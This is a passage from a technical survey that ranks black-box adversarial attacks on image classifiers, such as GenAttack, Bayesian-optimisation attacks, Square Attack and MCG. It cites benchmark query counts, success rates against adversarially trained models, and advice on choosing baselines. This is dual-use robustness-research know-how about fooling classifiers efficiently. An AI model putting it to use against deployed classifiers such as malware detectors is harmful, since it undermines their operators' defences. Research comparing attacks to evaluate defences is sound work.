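AttackBench tests only untargeted attacks, whereas Carlini and Wagner designed theirs to reach a chosen class. Some attacks in the benchmark aim for particular classes along the way, but any wrong answer counts as a success. The ranking could differ for targeted attacks, where the full-length CW attack did slightly better against DDN on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results also give little information about CW. To save time, Cinà and colleagues left out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and ran only nine for L2. DDN ranks first with 98.6, and CW isn't among the five attacks they list. The L0 version of CW has no score because it isn't among the benchmark's six L0 implementations.

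The rankings appear to have changed little since the benchmark's release. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results for the same 102 implementations and nine models, and again names DDN and APGD among the strongest attacks. New attacks can be added to the project's online leaderboard without rerunning the old ones. Every score is relative to the best distances found so far, so a new attack that finds closer adversarial examples can change the scores of all the others. A paper that cites an optimality score should therefore give the date or version of the leaderboard.

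The benchmark also covers only image classifiers and attacks that use gradients. Cinà and colleagues suggest extending it to black-box attacks and to other tasks, such as malware detection. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) covers one kind of black-box attack, which crafts images on a group of surrogate models. GenAttack uses neither gradients nor surrogates, so neither benchmark covers it.

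## How GenAttack ranks among later black-box attacks

The best direct evidence of how GenAttack ranks comes from *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, in which Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) reran it. They compared GenAttack, AutoZOOM and ZOO with their own score-based attack, which uses Bayesian optimisation.

### Bayesian optimisation against GenAttack

GenAttack builds each generation from the current population and ignores its earlier queries. Bayesian optimisation learns from all of them by repeating three steps:

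1. Fit a Gaussian process to the changes tried so far and their scores. This statistical model predicts the score of any untried change and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Choose the change with the best combination of predicted score and uncertainty, so that the search also explores regions it knows little about.
3. Query the model once with that change, and stop if it succeeds.

The score is log pₜ − log(1 − pₜ), the same as GenAttack's fitness.

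Bayesian optimisation of this kind usually handles at most about 20 variables, so Ru and colleagues search for the noise on a coarse grid and then enlarge it, as GenAttack does on ImageNet. Even a 14 by 14 grid has 196 values for a greyscale image and 588 for a colour one, so they tried two refinements. The additive version splits the grid values into groups and treats the score as a sum of one term per group. The adaptive version picks the grid size during the attack by checking which size best fits the earlier query results.

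All the attacks were targeted and used the L-infinity limits from the GenAttack paper: 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ru and colleagues attacked 50 images towards each of the nine wrong classes, with a limit of 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, they attacked 50 images towards one random class each, with a limit of 2,000 queries. They ran GenAttack themselves, using the original code and the recommended settings. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates and the means.

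| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean, with failures counted at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Bayesian, additive | 97% | 46 | 95 | 122 |
| MNIST | Bayesian, adaptive grid | 98% | 75 | 121 | 139 |
| MNIST | Bayesian, plain | 82% | 42 | 77 | 243 |
| MNIST | GenAttack | 92% | 146 | 217 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian, additive | 87% | 154 | 222 | 323 |
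| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian, adaptive grid | 87% | 159 | 234 | 334 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian, plain | 72% | 141 | 190 | 417 |
| CIFAR-10 | GenAttack | 68% | 246 | 329 | 544 |
| ImageNet | Bayesian, additive | 60% | 1,247 | 1,206 | 1,524 |
| ImageNet | Bayesian, adaptive grid | 32% | 922 | 938 | 1,660 |
| ImageNet | Bayesian, plain | 16% | 1,113 | 1,232 | 1,877 |
| ImageNet | GenAttack | 12% | 1,354 | 1,266 | 1,912 |

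The additive version clearly beats GenAttack on all three datasets, but the plain version fails more often than GenAttack on MNIST. On ImageNet, the plain version succeeds on 8 images and GenAttack on 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the refinements, not from Bayesian optimisation alone.

Ru and colleagues also let GenAttack continue until it matched their best success rate:

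| Dataset | Success rate to match | Best Bayesian version | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 833 queries | 3,500 queries |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | about 890 | 5,141 |
| ImageNet | 60% | 1,985 | 4,711 |

(For MNIST, the paper's text gives 2,500 queries for GenAttack and a caption gives 3,500. The text also says that 833 is 24% of GenAttack's number, which fits only 3,500.)

GenAttack needs 2.4 to 5.8 times as many queries here, but these figures are for the hardest images that each attack still has to solve. When each failure counts as using the full query limit, GenAttack's mean query count is 2.3 times that of the additive version on MNIST and 1.7 times on CIFAR-10.

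AutoZOOM did better than GenAttack on MNIST, with a success rate of 99%, but much worse on CIFAR-10 (38%) and ImageNet (one of 50 images). On CIFAR-10, GenAttack led at 1,000 queries, but AutoZOOM reached 87% after 3,880 queries, well before GenAttack did. Ru and colleagues gave AutoZOOM a small advantage by letting it exceed the perturbation limit at some pixels.

The main drawback of Bayesian optimisation is computing time. The Gaussian process must process every earlier query, so each step is slower than the last. Ru and colleagues recommend their attack only where queries cost much more than computation. It would therefore be a poor choice for an experiment that allows 100,000 queries to the experimenter's own model.

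### A stronger GenAttack than the published one

The rerun also suggests that a well-configured GenAttack needs fewer queries than the GenAttack paper reports. On MNIST, Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 996 queries, so only about half of their attacks succeeded within 1,000, compared with 92% in the rerun. On ImageNet, they report a median of 11,081 queries, but in the rerun GenAttack succeeded on 60% of images within 4,711 queries.

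The most likely reason is that Ru and colleagues had GenAttack search a small grid and enlarge it, in the same way as their own attack. On MNIST, GenAttack searched 196 values instead of 784. On ImageNet, it searched a 48 by 48 grid with 6,912 values, a quarter of the 27,648 in the GenAttack paper. Other settings may have contributed, since the values recommended in GenAttack's README differ from those in the paper. The ImageNet result comes from only 50 images, but the MNIST difference comes from 450 attacks and is too large to be chance.

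This matters for papers that copy GenAttack's published numbers. For example, GenGradAttack's median of 556 queries on MNIST is lower than GenAttack's published 996 but well above the 146 that Ru and colleagues found when they reran GenAttack. Counting the failed attacks would raise the 146 only a little. Using a coarser grid may therefore save more queries than adding estimated gradients, as GenGradAttack does.

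But no single grid size suits every image. Ru and colleagues tried seven sizes, from 6 by 6 to 18 by 18, on five CIFAR-10 images with their plain attack. The size with the highest success rate varied between images, and even for one image the fastest size depended on the target class. It's reasonable to try two or three grid sizes for a GenAttack baseline on separate images and keep the best.

### Newer genetic attacks

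Newer genetic algorithms are often hard to compare with GenAttack because the published results come from different settings. *MGAAttack* (2020) uses a microbial genetic algorithm, in which two members of the population compete and the loser copies some of the winner's values, then mutates. It searches a discrete set of changes and combines the target model's scores with transfer from other models. On ImageNet, it needs only 16 queries to fool a VGG19 network, with a success rate above 99.9%.

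GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries is about 700 times higher, but it comes from targeted attacks on a different network that used no other models. A fair comparison would use the same goal and starting images for both attacks.

Chen and colleagues compared POBA-GA with ZOO and AutoZOOM instead of GenAttack, and found that it produced smaller distortions than either. POBA-GA's low query counts include only the queries up to its first success. The attack then keeps reducing the distortion, and one of the low distortions they report took 54,000 queries.

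Ru and colleagues' experiment is the most useful of these comparisons because it uses the same images, targets and perturbation limits for GenAttack and its main rival. Vemparala and colleagues' experiment is less useful here because it used GenAttack to compare networks rather than attacks.

### How Square Attack searches

Square Attack has the same access to the model as GenAttack but searches a much smaller set of images. Its L-infinity version changes every pixel value up or down by the full perturbation limit, unless the value would leave the valid range. At each step, it picks a random square patch, tries new signs for the changes inside it, and keeps the result if the score improves.

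The two-pixel example shows why this restriction can help. With a limit of 0.3, the allowed changes form a square, and Square Attack considers only its four corners:

| Change | Margin |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 4.1 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 2.3 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 1.7 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.1 |

If the attack starts at (0.3, −0.3) and flips the sign of the first change, it succeeds on its second query. GenAttack has to find the sizes of both changes as well as their signs, and its solution in the earlier example, (−0.30, −0.29), was almost at the same corner. When the margin is linear, the best change within an L-infinity limit is always at a corner, so an attack can search only the corners without missing it. Real networks aren't linear, but treating the margin as linear is a good approximation when the perturbation limit is small.

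Changing a whole patch at once also makes each query more informative, since changing a single pixel may barely affect the score. GenAttack gets a similar benefit from its reduced grid on ImageNet. Square Attack pushes nearly every pixel to the limit, so its L2 distortion is close to the largest possible. That's acceptable in an L-infinity comparison, but it would hurt Square Attack's ranking in a table that also compares L2 distortion.

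### Attacks that need more than scores

Many of the most efficient newer attacks use surrogates, but in different ways:

- PRGF estimates the target's gradient from random directions, but uses the surrogate's gradient to choose better directions.
- BASES makes adversarial examples on several surrogates at once and uses queries only to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets.
- CG-Attack learns from a surrogate which kinds of changes tend to work, then improves them with an evolution strategy. It's probably the closest of these attacks to GenAttack.
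- MCG trains a generator, a network that proposes a change for any given image. It adapts the generator to each image, updates the surrogate to imitate the target's answers, and passes the proposed image to an ordinary attack as a starting point.

Other attacks need training data or a pre-trained model instead of a surrogate classifier. AdvFlow, for example, draws its changes from a pre-trained generative model. Square Attack, NES, Bandits and Bayesian optimisation need only the scores, as GenAttack does. PPBA and SignHunter also need only the scores. PPBA makes random changes to an image's low frequencies, and SignHunter flips the signs of the changes region by region.

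### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 29 attacks that query the target model (16 score-based and 13 hard-label) and 30 that only transfer images from surrogate models.

The 16 score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues selected don't include GenAttack, ZOO or AutoZOOM. They wanted a mix of older and newer methods from different families, and they don't describe any test in which GenAttack did badly, so its absence isn't evidence that it's weak.

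For attacks that query the model, the benchmark uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The main settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 models | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 |
| Ordinary ImageNet models | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 |
| Adversarially trained models | two for CIFAR-10, three for ImageNet |
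| Perturbation limits | 0.03 in L-infinity, 3 in L2 |
| Query limit, untargeted | 10,000 |
| Query limit, targeted | 100,000 |
| Target class | the one with the median logit |

Zheng and colleagues raised the limit for targeted attacks because most attacks would otherwise fail on every image. They took each attack's settings from its original paper where possible. Their mean and median query counts cover only successful attacks, so the counts are biased in the way described above when success rates differ.

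The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from the BlackboxBench leaderboard. They are almost certainly for targeted L-infinity attacks, since some mean query counts exceed 10,000, the limit for untargeted attacks, and BABIES, an L2 attack, is missing. On ResNet-50, every attack succeeded on at least 97.8% of images, so the query counts are comparable. The last two columns give success rates on an adversarially trained model and on a model that adds random noise to each input.

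| Attack | Mean queries, ResNet-50 | Median queries, ResNet-50 | Success, adversarially trained | Success, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG followed by Square Attack | 158 | 64 | 17.4% | 84.5% |
| PPBA | 490 | 267 | 11.4% | 74.4% |
| Square Attack | 605 | 389 | 11.2% | 68.7% |
| CG-Attack | 629 | 479 | 16.8% | 82.2% |
| SignHunter | 857 | 445 | 9.2% | 66.2% |
| Bandits | 1,098 | 632 | 0% | 35.1% |
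| Parsimonious attack | 1,175 | 678 | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| ZO-signSGD | 2,235 | 1,056 | 0% | 76.0% |
| NES | 2,436 | 1,365 | 0% | 75.0% |
| NP-Attack | 2,654 | 1,278 | 14.3% | 78.2% |
| AdvFlow | 2,987 | 1,465 | 13.2% | 79.8% |

The first and third rows show how much a surrogate can help. Both use Square Attack, but with MCG's starting images its median query count falls from 389 to 64. This agrees with Suya and colleagues' result for their hybrid.

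Among attacks without surrogates, PPBA needs fewer queries than Square Attack in this table and succeeds more often against random noise. NES also succeeds more often than Square Attack against random noise, although it needs about four times as many queries on the ordinary network. NES averages over many random samples, whereas Square Attack keeps or rejects a patch after one comparison, which noise can easily reverse.

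Zheng and colleagues found that four attacks that use surrogate models, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack, reached high success rates with the fewest queries in untargeted L-infinity attacks on ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter stood out among those that estimate gradients. Fu and colleagues cite the benchmark as ranking Square Attack first among score-based attacks, which is correct only if attacks that use surrogate models are excluded.

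The advantage of surrogates can also disappear at tight limits. At an L-infinity limit of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both reached 31%, the highest success rate of any score-based attack. At 32/255, every attack except NES succeeded on all images, so that limit is no use for telling good attacks from mediocre ones.

Surrogates also have to resemble the target. In one of BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 settings, the best transfer attack used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its surrogate. The attack's images fooled an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 98% of the time but an adversarially trained one only 5.1% of the time. In 17 settings, Brau and colleagues tested transfer attacks that use groups of surrogates and found that refining the images with queries helped little or not at all. This finding contradicts earlier claims for those attacks, though it isn't a direct test of MCG.

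For the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found nearly the same success rates, query counts and rankings each time. Results varied widely between individual images from the same class, so a comparison on 50 images is much less certain. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so results on one older network may not carry over to newer designs.

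### What the benchmark implies about GenAttack

NES allows a rough comparison between GenAttack and the attacks in the benchmark. GenAttack and NES have nearly the same published median query count on Inception v3. In the CIFAR-10 table, the median query count for NES was 3.5 times that of Square Attack. If GenAttack performs like NES on other models too, Square Attack should need roughly a third as many queries as the published version of GenAttack.

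This estimate has two weaknesses. It combines results from different datasets, and the coarser grid in Ru and colleagues' experiment probably cut GenAttack's median by more than half. A well-configured GenAttack may therefore be much closer to Square Attack than the estimate suggests.

Other indirect evidence also favours Square Attack. Its median of 389 queries on CIFAR-10 is about half of GenAttack's 804, even though its perturbation limit was tighter (0.03 compared with 0.05). But the networks were different, and GenAttack's figure comes from a run without a reduced grid. Suya and colleagues also found that a different Bayesian optimisation attack needed more queries than Square Attack. Together, these results make it likely that Square Attack is the stronger baseline, but a direct comparison on the same images would be better evidence than all of these results combined.

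The results on adversarially trained models are another reason for caution. Even MCG had only a 17.4% success rate against the CIFAR-10 model in the table. GenAttack's 95% against ensemble adversarial training isn't comparable, because that test used an older ImageNet defence and a looser perturbation limit.

### Baselines in recent papers

Square Attack appears to have become a common reference for score-based attacks. In 2026, it was the baseline for RIBA and the only attack that Fu and colleagues ran against their defence. Neither GenAttack nor the standard Square Attack is a natural baseline for attacks that paint patches or strokes, and Gupta and colleagues (2026) used IMPACT and Patch-RS instead. IMPACT is evolutionary, so researchers still use evolutionary search in some comparisons that leave out GenAttack.

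GenAttack was still the main baseline for GenGradAttack in 2024. When an attack modifies an earlier one, the earlier attack is often the most informative baseline, even if it's no longer one of the strongest.

Hard-label attacks have their own baselines, since they can't use the scores that GenAttack needs. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, 2026) compares the running time of a new attack, DACES, with that of HSJA, CGBA, TA and (1+1)-CMA-ES. The evolution strategy, (1+1)-CMA-ES, was the slowest in the GPU comparison. It averaged 300.5 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 25.0 for DACES. Hard-label attacks belong in a comparison with GenAttack only as baselines with less access to the model.

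### When to run GenAttack

GenAttack is most useful as a baseline for new genetic algorithms. If a new attack uses different crossover or mutation, comparing it with GenAttack shows whether those changes help, as long as both attacks use the same grid, population size and starting images. The table should still include Square Attack, because a new genetic algorithm could improve on GenAttack and still be worse than Square Attack's simple random search.

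GenAttack is also a sensible baseline for targeted L-infinity attacks. The GenAttack paper and a paper by Ru and colleagues both report results under the same perturbation limits, so an experimenter can check whether a new run is plausible. For untargeted attacks, which GenAttack's code doesn't support, Square Attack is the better choice.

A third use is testing models without usable gradients. GenAttack can reveal that a defence only hides its gradients, but so can Square Attack, probably with fewer queries. If the defence also adds random noise, NES or AdvFlow is also worth running, since both succeeded more often than Square Attack against the noisy model in BlackboxBench.

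The right companion depends on what the new attack claims to do well:

| New attack | Stronger baseline to run beside GenAttack |
|---|---|
| Uses only scores, L-infinity limit | Square Attack, and PPBA if time allows |
| Works with very few queries | Bayesian optimisation, additive version |
| Uses surrogates | MCG followed by Square Attack |
| Targets models that add random noise | NES or AdvFlow |

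Square Attack is usually the best choice when there is time for only one score-based baseline. If there is time to add GenAttack as a second, it should use a tuned reduced grid, even on small images, because the version in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments is too easy to beat.
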